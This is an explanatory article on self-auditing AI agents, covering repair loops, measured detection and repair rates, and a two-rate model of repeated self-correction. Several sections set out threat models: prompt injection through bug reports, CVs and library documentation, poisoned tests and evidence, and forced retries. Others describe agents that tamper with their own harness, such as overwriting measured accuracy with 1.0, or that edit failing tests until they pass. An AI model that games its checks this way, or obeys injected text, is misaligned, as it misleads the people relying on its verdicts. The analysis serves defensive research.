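# Adversarial attacks on agents that audit and repair themselves

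## What is a self-auditing agent, and which parts of its check could an attacker reach?

A self-auditing agent is an AI agent that judges its own work and uses that judgement to decide whether to repair or release it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and chooses the next action, until some condition ends the run. Coding agents are a familiar example. Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, lists three phases: gather context, take action, verify results. OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026) describes a similar cycle of review, repair and validation for its own agent, Codex. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the term "self-auditing" to an agent that inspects its own reasoning, edits the steps that fail and acts only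 when no violation remains.

Companies build agents this way partly because human attention is scarce. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* warns that a person who has to check everything an agent writes becomes the bottleneck. The agent therefore checks its own work first. But whether the work is released then depends on the agent's verdict, so anyone who can sway that verdict can influence what gets released.

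### The loop, step by step

Suppose an agent maintains an open-source billing program, and a user reports that the program charges the wrong amount to customers who signed up on 29 February.

The agent reads the bug report, the source files that calculate the charge and the documentation of a date library that the program imports, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The model or step that produces the patch is the generator. The agent then checks the patch by running the project's tests, rereading its own changes and perhaps writing a new test that reproduces the error. The model, test or program that judges the patch is the checker, and in a self-auditing agent it is often the same model as the generator. If the checker flags a fault, the agent sends the verdict back to the generator, which repairs the patch. The agent then checks the patch again, because the repair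 may contain new faults. Once the patch passes, the agent releases it into the program.

Real loops vary on this pattern. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, engineers tell Codex to review its own changes, ask other agents for reviews, and repeat until every agent reviewer approves. Not every run ends in a release. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) lists five end states (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, out of budget) and insists that an error or running out of budget must never count as success.

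Macedo also ranks checks by rigour. Deterministic checks, such as an assertion that either holds or fails, rank highest. Next are rules applied to the text, then slow evidence from the field such as a customer's response, then a model that scores the work against a rubric, and last a human who approves it. Macedo read fifty published loops and classified them by hand. Of these, 35 depend mainly on the top two levels and 11 on a model's judgement.

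Much of what the billing agent reads comes from people it has no particular reason to trust. Anybody can file a bug report, and outside volunteers wrote the date library, its documentation and the comments in its code.

### Where the idea came from

In late 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a training method built on self-critique. A model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against a principle from a short written list (the "constitution") and rewrote it. The model repeated the critique and rewrite with principles drawn at random, and the researchers then trained a model on the final versions. The self-critique produced training data, so it did not decide whether a particular answer reached a user.

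Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, moved the critique to the moment of use. One model $M$ does everything, under three different prompts. Given a task $x$, it writes a first output $y_0$, then feedback $fb_t$ on the current output, then a new output:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$
$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$
$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

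The sign $\|$ joins pieces of text. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal. $M$ is in every line, so a misconception in the model can shape both the output and the feedback. $x$ is also in every line, so a sentence that an attacker slips into the task material reaches the generator, the checker and the repair.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with three components. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes down what went wrong and stores the note for the next attempt. For programming tasks, the agent writes and runs up to six tests of its own. Shinn and colleagues noted that a wrong program can pass weak tests, so the agent submits it too early, and that a correct program can fail a badly written test, which is a false alarm. They preferred the false alarm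 because the agent may still work out that the test is at fault and leave the code alone.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) introduced outside tools. Models struggle to judge whether their own statements are true, so CRITIC lets the model consult a search engine or run code. The model writes the query, then uses the tool's result to critique and correct its answer. Later work often calls all of these methods "self-correction". *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, divides self-correction into initial response, feedback and refinement. It found little evidence that self-correction succeeds in general tasks when a model has only its own prompted feedback.

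The designers of these loops wanted fewer harmful answers, cleaner code, and more accurate facts. Nothing in the designs protects the check from somebody who wants bad work to pass. Even in the "adversarial auditing" of Yuan and colleagues, the agent stress-tests its own reasoning and faces no outside opponent.

### The self-repair criterion

The self-repair criterion is the claim that an agent may be relied on because its own checks find its faults and its own repairs remove them. The phrase has no settled meaning in the research literature, but the claim is implicit wherever an agent's own approval is enough for release. For any given fault it holds only if four things happen:

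1. The checker detects the fault.
2. The checker reports it in the verdict.
3. The agent acts on the verdict.
4. The repair removes the fault without breaking something else.

Detecting a flaw is different from reporting it, though the two are easily confused. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on separate tasks, including answering yes or no on whether a text contains a flaw, describing the flaw, and rewriting the text in light of the criticism. A model could do well on the yes-or-no question and still write a review of the billing patch that never mentions leap years.

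Acting on the verdict is a separate step that can also fail. An agent can note that the patch fails for some customers and submit it anyway, or the software around the model can lose the verdict before anything acts on it. Yuan and colleagues confine each repair to the steps that the audit faulted, to prevent needless changes. They then audit again, since correcting one violation can expose another.

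Two rates summarize the four conditions. The detection rate is the share of faulty work that the checker flags, which covers detecting and reporting. The repair rate is the share of flagged faulty work that ends up correct, which covers acting and repairing. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 20 are wrong. With a detection rate of 70%, the checker flags 14 of them, and with a repair rate of 50%, seven of those end up correct. The six that the checker missed are released without repair. If the checker also flags eight of the 80 sound patches, these false alarms lead to repairs on working code, which may break some of it.

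A single rate can hide the fact that the missed faults are all of one type. A blind spot is a class of faults that a checker systematically misses. When the generator and checker fail together for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In the billing example, a model that misunderstands the leap-year rule may write a patch with the wrong charge and then a test that expects that charge, so the test passes. Anthropic's course material suggests running the final check in a fresh context, so that the assumptions behind the code do not bias the verdict. This removes the earlier conversation, but the model's own misunderstandings remain.

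### What an outside attacker could influence

An attacker can influence the agent without breaking into its code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a paper on agents caught in endless loops, assumes an attacker who cannot modify the source code, configuration or trusted tools but can send ordinary inputs, such as documents, issue reports and support tickets. Through these inputs, the attacker can influence what the agent retrieves, what its tools return and which errors it runs into.

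In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) write a model's judgement as $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$. Here $X_n$ is the work under judgement, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, examples, earlier conversation), $P_\theta$ is the judging model and $R$ is the verdict, which software often then turns into a score or label. The formula suggests four points of attack on an agent that judges its own work.

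The task material influences every later step, so an attacker who alters it can mislead the check without changing the check itself. If the bug report falsely states that customers who signed up on 29 February owe nothing in non-leap years, the generator may write that rule into the program, and a checker that reads the same report will find the patch correct.

An attacker could also reach the evidence that the checker reads, such as test output, logs, search results or documentation. Someone who controls one of these sources can supply false support for a patch, or omit a fact that would have exposed its flaws. Mechanical checks have this weakness too. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) considers programs that test whether an attack on a computer system has worked. One example is a rule that searches a server's response for certain marker text. Whoever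 controls the server can send that text whether or not the attack worked, so the rule does not, in the paper's phrase, separate data from verdict.

An attacker may also reach the standard the agent checks against, which could be the test files, the project's written rules for contributors, or the rubric for a model judge. On an open-source project, a stranger can propose a new test. If the test expects the wrong charge and someone accepts it, every later patch must produce that wrong charge to pass.

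The last part of the check is the ordinary software that turns a verdict into an action. It extracts "pass" or "fail" from the model's text, counts the retries and decides what to do when a tool times out. An attacker who can trigger errors might get a patch released because the check never finished. An attacker might instead keep the agent retrying, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* points out that the limits meant to prevent this may be missing or may cover only part of the loop. So an attacker may have a use for false alarms as well as missed faults, since a checker that rejects good work can stall a project or push the agent into damaging correct code.

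An attacker can use prompt injection at any of these points, by placing text in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never talks to the model and instead plants the text where the model is likely to retrieve it, for instance in code that other projects import. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives an example of an attack on a checker. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. David C attributes the problem to how language models work. A database can keep commands apart from stored data, but a model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes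 next. The false bug report about leap years, by contrast, contains a lie but no instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would let it through.

### Checks that bend with no attacker present

An agent can also corrupt its own check. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that runs the model, scores it and keeps the records. Such an agent tries out changes and keeps the variants that score well. Some changes raise the score without improving the work, which Wang and colleagues call harness tampering. In one illustration, two edited lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. They define tampering by what changed in the code, regardless of what the model intended.

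That process is driven by an optimisation that rewards the score, with no outsider involved. An outside attacker has a goal but can usually act only through ordinary inputs, while the self-improving agent can write to the scoring code directly. The billing agent could do something similar on a small scale by editing the failing test until it passes.

An attacker who cannot edit the project's tests may be able to plant text that gets the agent to edit them. Security engineers call a component a "confused deputy" when it has high privileges and carries out a request for somebody with low ones, and David C argues that language models are inherently prone to this. A list of what the attacker cannot modify is therefore reassuring only if the agent cannot modify those things either.

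### Attackers who adapt

How well a check resists attack depends on how much the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it over repeated attempts. The idea comes from earlier research on fooling image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses that knowledge. The paper also recommends trying many attacks and counting the most successful one against each image, so that a defence gets no credit for stopping only the attacks it handles well.

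For model judges, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who knows the judge's instructions, filtering rules or detection method from one who watches the replies and adapts during the exchange. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) stresses that repeated attempts favour the attacker, who learns from each failure while a fixed defence stays the same. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts tests with fixed attacks as a baseline but warns that they leave out what a resourceful adversary would do next. Open-source projects make it easier for such an adversary to adapt, because the tests are public, the agent's instructions may be too, and a rejected bug report is easy to rewrite.

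OpenAI's guide to repair loops says that the pattern works wherever "trustworthy feedback" can measure the agent's output. The strictest candidate for such feedback is an external check, whose standard, evidence and verdict the agent can neither write nor alter. Using an outside tool doesn't make a check external. CRITIC uses a search engine outside the model, but the model writes both the query and the verdict. A deterministic test, at the top of Macedo's ladder, doesn't qualify either if it sits in a folder that the agent can edit. The billing project could get closer by keeping a second copy of its tests on a machine that the agent cannot write to, and letting that machine run them and decide on the release. This restricts only the agent, so the check will still be wrong if a stranger can get a bad test into the second copy.

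## How often do agents find and fix their own mistakes when nobody interferes?

An agent can fail the self-repair criterion even when nobody attacks it. If it normally misses half of its own mistakes, someone who wants bad work released may only need to wait for a mistake to get through. Researchers began measuring these failures in 2023, on chatbots that had no tools and could only reread their own answers.

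### Why early models made their answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again with no outside information. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on the same problems, but its score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Rewording the review prompt did not help.

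Earlier papers had reported large gains, and Huang and colleagues traced some of these to the stopping rule. In those experiments the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped once the answer was right, so only wrong answers got another try. Under that rule GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions, but on a multiple-choice test even random guessing gains from extra tries. Without the key, the model has to decide for itself whether to change its answer. On the mathematics problems GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did switch, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

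Other gains came from a weak initial prompt. One task in the Self-Refine paper was to write text containing certain given words, and the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the original prompt, the model's first attempt scored 81.8%, compared with 61.1% after self-correction with the weaker prompt. Self-correction then lowered the 81.8% to 75.1%.

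Kamoi and colleagues looked for similar flaws across the literature and concluded that feedback was the bottleneck, since models could usually improve their work when given reliable criticism. They found that self-correction worked in three circumstances. In some studies, the model had a reliable outside source of feedback, such as a program that ran its code. In others, researchers had trained the model specifically to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples. Self-correction also worked on some tasks that are much easier to check than to do. For example, a list of politicians born in New York is hard to compile from memory, but a model can check the names one at a time.

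### What training changed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and tried to correct it through training. Before this training, the model got 52.6% of a standard set of mathematics problems right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. Its second attempt corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

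Showing the model examples of successful corrections mostly taught it to keep its answers unchanged. Kumar and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on its own attempts. When they rewarded only right answers, the model could earn the reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it, so they added a bonus for improving between the two attempts. This turned the loss of 11.2 points into a gain of 4.4, which they believe was the first clearly positive result for intrinsic self-correction.

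Newer "reasoning models" write out their working at length before they answer, and much of it looks like self-review. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of these models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the later passages ended with the same answer or another right one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reviewing took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

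Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on worked solutions containing little or a lot of this reviewing. Training on more of it raised scores by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. So self-review no longer does the harm that Huang and colleagues measured, but it doesn't fix many mistakes either. The study covers only reviewing after a first complete answer, so it leaves out mistakes that a model catches partway through a calculation.

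### Ten agents and their first complete solutions

An agent can run its work and see what happens, which should give it some of the reliable feedback that a chatbot lacks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They ran ten models three times each on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. All ten ran inside the same simple software, whose basic instructions don't tell the model to check its work.

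An agent's final score doesn't show whether its work was correct when it checked it, so the score can't show whether the check was any good. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for the moment in each run when the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on where that moment fell and whether the agent's first round of checks exposed an error. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh copy of the task and ran the benchmark's official evaluator on the result.

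In one run, the model GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof that $n + m = m + n$ in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It filled in the missing steps to produce a first complete solution, then ran the compiler, which rejected it. The model corrected the faulty step, recompiled the proof without errors and stopped. In the study's terms, the first solution was wrong, the check detected the error and the repair succeeded.

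Agents checked their work in 99.53% of the runs that reached a complete solution, though a check could be as simple as listing the files to confirm that one exists. The checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions (the detection rate), and the agents fixed 49.36% of these detected errors (the repair rate). When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. A pass was much less reliable, since only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right.

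The averages hide a pattern, visible in these six of the ten models (all figures are percentages):

| Model | First solution right | Detection rate | Repair rate | Passed solutions that were right | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
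| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| Average of all ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

The stronger models detect a smaller share of their own errors but repair a larger share of those they detect. Their detection rate may be lower because they avoid most of the crude mistakes that weaker models make, such as code that crashes, and their remaining mistakes are harder to notice. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that the repair rate tracks final accuracy almost perfectly across the ten models (a correlation of 0.98), but a generally capable model would do well on both, so this doesn't show that better repair causes the higher scores.

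On twenty hand-labelled runs, the three judging models gave fully correct labels between 77% and 87% of the time, so the reported figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. The judges also counted an error as detected whenever it was visible in the output of a check, even if the agent at first overlooked it, so agents may have noticed fewer than 61% of their errors.

### How many wrong solutions the loop removes

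Multiplying the two rates gives $0.6143 \times 0.4936 \approx 0.30$, so agents find about 30% of the wrong solutions in the first round of checks and end up fixing them.

At the average rates, the agent's first complete solution is right on 32 of 100 tasks and wrong on 68. The checks expose an error in 42 of the wrong solutions, and the agent fixes 21 of those. That leaves 26 with errors the checks missed and 21 with errors the agent failed to fix after the checks exposed them. On these figures, a perfect detector would still leave many faults unless the agent also got better at repair.

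The best evidence for self-checking is the improvement between the first complete solution and the last. Average accuracy rose by 25.4 points, from 31.93% to 57.34%, and every model gained at least 14.6. This is far more than chatbots gained by rereading their answers. It is also more than the 21 points calculated above, and for some models the difference is large. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 36.5 points, but detected and repaired errors account for only about 20 of them. Luo and colleagues classified only the first round of checks, so an agent that approved its draft in that round but improved it later would raise the gain without raising the detection rate. The 30% is therefore not an upper limit on what an agent fixes by the end.

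Some of the gain is ordinary debugging. An agent's first complete solution may be a program it has never run, and human programmers don't expect such a draft to work either. Still, an agent that stopped at that draft would do much worse. The self-repair criterion depends mostly on the state of the work when the agent stops, and even the best agents in the study ended with a wrong solution on more than a fifth of the tasks.

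### What a pass is worth

Suppose the billing agent reports that its patch passed its own check. How likely the patch is to be right depends on both the detection rate and how often the agent's patches are right before the check.

Let $a$ be the share of solutions that are right before the check, $c$ the share of right solutions that pass, and $m$ the share of wrong solutions that pass. Bayes' rule then gives

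$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a\,c}{a\,c + (1-a)\,m}$$

In the study by Luo and colleagues, $a$ averages 0.319 and $c$ averages 0.903. The share of errors that the checks did not detect, $m$, is about 0.386, ignoring the fewer than 1% of checks that gave no usable result. These values give 52%, close to the measured 51.52%.

Even with the same checker, the chance that a passing solution is right depends on how hard the task is. If 10% of first solutions are right, a solution that passes has a 21% chance of being right. That chance rises to 70% if 50% of first solutions are right, and to 95% if 90% are. A check that looks excellent on easy tasks can therefore be of little use on hard ones. A pass always multiplies the odds that the solution is right by $c/m$, or about 2.3.

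This also explains why, in the table, a solution that passes Qwen3.5-9B's check is right only 30% of the time, against 64% for GPT-5.5, even though Qwen has a much higher detection rate. GPT-5.5's check is less informative, since a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 1.8, compared with 3.1 for Qwen. But GPT-5.5 starts with four times as many right solutions. Much of the reason to trust a solution that passes a strong model's check is that the model's first attempts are often right.

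*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on features that grow over several stages. At each stage the agent extends its own earlier code, and hidden tests check the result, but the agent does not see the outcome. Across all stages, the new behaviour passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time. When the agent's last self-test had passed, the figure was 52.7%, so a pass multiplied the odds of passing the hidden tests by only about 1.1. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, the work was right 68.6% of the time after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one. None of the ten models is among the newest.

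Stages succeeded far more often after a success than after a failure, and a passing self-test barely changed the odds. When the previous stage had succeeded, 70.2% of next stages succeeded, as did 71.3% of those with a passing self-test. When the previous stage had failed, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. The agent saw passing tests in both situations, but in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, it did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection was a larger obstacle than repair.

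To check whether the hidden tests demanded things that nobody had asked for, the first author sampled 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the first expectation that the code failed to meet had a basis in the specifications or in the code that the agent started from.

A pass is much weaker evidence that the work is correct in this study than in the one on terminal tasks. The tasks differ, but the timing of the check probably matters too. Luo and colleagues looked at the first check on a first draft, when plenty of obvious errors remain. Wang and colleagues looked at the last test before the agent stopped, by which time the agent has usually fixed whatever its tests could find, and the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. An agent decides on release at that later point, so the weaker figure is probably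 more relevant to the self-repair criterion.

### Does it help to make the agent a hostile critic?

If agents approve too much of their own work, one remedy is to tell them to be harsher. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. After it submitted a patch, the researchers prompted it to assume the patch was wrong and review it as a hostile critic. It had to work out the right behaviour from the problem report before looking at the patch again, run the tests, try unusual inputs and reject any change that merely hid a symptom. It could do this up to three times, without feedback from the official grader.

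The hostile review did not help. The agent resolved 184 of the 500 problems, compared with 189 for an agent that made a single attempt. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the review did harm, but the reviewing agent used 4.6 times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the review passes changed no code. Going by the single-attempt result, roughly 62% of the patches were wrong, so any given pass must have left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

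A baseline that made fresh, independent attempts worked better than the hostile review, resolving 221 problems with about 30% fewer steps. Huang and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they had several copies of a chatbot criticise one another's answers to mathematics problems. Nine responses produced this way gave 83.0% accuracy, whereas a majority vote among nine independent answers gave 88.2%. In the coding experiment, the agent kept returning to its first guess, editing an average of only 1.10 different places in the code across all its attempts at a problem. If the fault was elsewhere, reviewing the same place again could not fix it.

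The result comes from one small model. A stronger one might make better use of the same instructions, but there is some reason to doubt it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished pieces of code, half of which were wrong. On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the right code. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for right code, so making such a reviewer stricter would mostly replace missed faults with rejections of correct code.

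The same agents did better when they were told that their work had failed. Cuadron and Gupta gave them chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. Working alone, the agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when each failed request was followed by a message saying only that verification had failed, and they had one chance to repair the work. More than half of the errors remained after the repair attempt, and the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

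## When does repeated self-repair lead to correct work?

An agent whose first repair leaves half of its errors in place can check and repair its work again. Each extra round can both fix remaining errors and introduce new ones, so whether the work ends up correct depends on how often the agent does each.

### A model with two rates

Suppose each round fixes a share $r$ of the wrong work and breaks a share $b$ of the correct work. If a share $a_t$ of the work is correct after $t$ rounds, the next round gives

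$$a_{t+1} = (1-b)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t)$$

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and breakages cancel out, so that $r(1-a) = b\,a$. Solving for $a$ gives the limit:

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+b}$$

As long as $r+b$ is between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the distance to this limit by $1-r-b$. An agent that starts below the limit improves, and one that starts above it gets worse. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy.

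Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo. They used the rates measured in one round to predict accuracy over five, and the predictions closely matched the results. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. Each round repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer, so the rounds were much alike and the rates were unlikely to change much.

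Suppose a checker detects 60% of faulty work and the agent repairs half of what it detects, so $r = 0.30$. This is close to the share of errors that the terminal agents in the study by Luo and colleagues found and fixed. The checker also wrongly flags 10% of correct work, and the agent breaks half of that, so $b = 0.05$. With repeated rounds, the share of correct work approaches $0.30/0.35$, or 86%. An agent that starts with 60% of its work correct reaches 69% after one round and 75% after two. An agent that starts at 95% falls to 92% after one round.

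Suppose an attacker cuts the detection rate to 10%. The agent still repairs half of the errors it detects, so $r$ falls to 0.05 and the limit to 50%. An agent that starts at 60% accuracy then falls to 56% after five rounds, whereas it would have reached 83% without the attack. Most of that gap comes from repairs the agent no longer makes. An attacker who triggers false alarms does damage faster. If the checker flags 40% of correct work, $b$ rises to 0.20, and an agent that starts at 80% drops to 70% in a single round.

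| Illustrative case | $r$ | $b$ | Limit | After five rounds, from 60% | After five rounds, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| Detection cut to 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 56% | 68% |
| False alarms raised to 40% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Both attacks | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | 29% | 34% |

The agent's approval rate can hide the attack on detection. Before the attack, the checker passes 90% of correct work and 40% of wrong work, so when 60% of the work is correct, it approves 70% overall. After the attack, it passes 90% of both, so a pass no longer helps tell correct work from wrong work. Someone who watches only the approval rate would see it rise from 70% to 90% just as accuracy begins to fall.

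### The same rates can help one agent and harm another

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same accounting as a break-even rule. A round helps only if

$$r > \frac{a}{1-a}\,b$$

For a round of repair to raise accuracy, $r$ must be more than three times $b$ when accuracy is 75%, and more than nineteen times $b$ when it is 95%. At 95%, a round that breaks more than 5.3% of correct work lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. Reitich applied this accounting to the GPT-4 result from Huang and colleagues, in which the first round of self-review lowered the number of right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183. GPT-4 could have repaired at most the nine answers that were wrong to begin with, so it must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones. That is only 4% to 9% of its right answers, but there were too few errors to repair to make up for the loss.

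Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 open models fixed wrong answers and broke right ones on tests of reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Two Llama models each fixed 35% of their wrong answers but had opposite results because they started at different accuracies. Llama-3.1-70B broke 5.4% of its right answers on the reading test, so revision lowers its accuracy if it starts above a limit of about 87%. It started at 89% and lost 1.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B broke 19.1% of its right answers in mathematics, which puts its limit at about 65%. It started at 17% and gained 25.5 points.

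Some of that gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that a scoring program may fail to read an answer because of its format. If the model fixes the format in the second round, the program records a repair even though the answer was already correct. A score of 17% is low for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, so misread answers could explain part of its improvement.

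### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that $r$ and $b$ stay constant across rounds. Results from *SEPAL* (2026), a system in which language models revise answers in response to criticism, allow a rough test of this assumption. Initial accuracy was 72.6%. The first round corrected 6.50% of all answers and broke 3.19%, which gives $r \approx 0.24$ and $b \approx 0.04$. With those rates, the model predicts 81% accuracy after four rounds, but SEPAL reached only 76%. Nearly nine-tenths of the total gain came in the first round.

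The share of remaining errors fixed in each round, $r$, likely falls because the errors that survive are the harder ones. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. Suppose an agent has 100 errors, half easy and half hard, and each round fixes 60% of the remaining easy errors but none of the hard ones. The first round fixes 30 of 100 errors ($r$ = 0.30) and the second fixes 12 of the remaining 70 ($r$ = 0.17). By the third round, $r$ is 0.08. A limit calculated from the first round would be far too optimistic. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that most of the improvement came from the first correction, and *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that repeated self-revision stopped helping almost at once.

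The breakage rate can also change. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested eight open models in a loop that ends as soon as the model judges its answer correct. In later rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised far fewer of the right ones as correct. Selection probably explains part of this, because a right answer stays in the loop only if the model has already misjudged it. Overall, the loop still did more good than harm, correcting 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and breaking 3.9% of the initially right ones.

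Both rates also depend on what the model reads while it revises. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that had passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the model also received material that another model had written to help, it broke 100 of the same 357. The experiment left out programs that had failed their tests, so it doesn't show whether the extra material also helps with repairs.

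In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), small open models repaired their answers to 300 problems in every round, whatever the checker's verdict. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds. The researchers switched to a mismatched prompt from the third round on, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth. Accuracy on fresh attempts at the same problems stayed between 47% and 85%, so the collapse came from repeatedly rewriting the same answers. In a related test, checkers approved 24% of the repairs that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

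An agent could avoid such a collapse by stopping once it passes its limit, but this requires knowing the limit. This break-even accuracy ranged from 95% down to 29% across the settings that Wu and colleagues measured. Their stopping rule estimates it from past checks and up to 300 labelled repairs. In one difficult setting, the rule ended at 72% accuracy, whereas five compulsory rounds of repair ended at 12%. Making no repairs gave 70%, so the rule's main benefit was to prevent needless repairs. With a checker that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, the rule lowered accuracy from 80% to 22%. A cruder rule, which kept the original answer unless a new one beat it by at least five of eight votes, ended at 79%.

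An attacker who weakens the checker after the agent has estimated its rates creates a similar problem, because the limit falls and the agent keeps repairing past it. The attacker can also reintroduce faults. If a hostile contributor does this to another 10% of the correct work each round, $b$ in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and the limit falls from 86% to 67%. This estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that the checker catches the new faults as often as the old ones. If the attacker picks a fault that the checker cannot detect, $r$ and the limit are both zero for that fault. In the billing project, each new patch could bring back the wrong leap-year rule, and if the false bug report is still in the task material, the agent reads it again during every repair.

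### Auditors that broke more than they fixed

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, counted repairs and breakages while developing a system that improves agents automatically. The system proposes changes to the software around a model, including new self-checks, tests them on practice tasks, and keeps the ones that help. It rejected the checks that re-examined every finished answer.

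One of these auditors worked on AMA-Bench, a set of questions about records of agents using tools. It compared each draft answer with the raw record and was told to trust the record over the draft. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting 5 that had been wrong and spoiling 9 that had been right. About 30% of the answers had been right beforehand, so it corrected roughly 6% of the wrong answers ($r$) and spoiled roughly 25% of the right ones ($b$). At those rates, repeated audits would push accuracy towards 19%.

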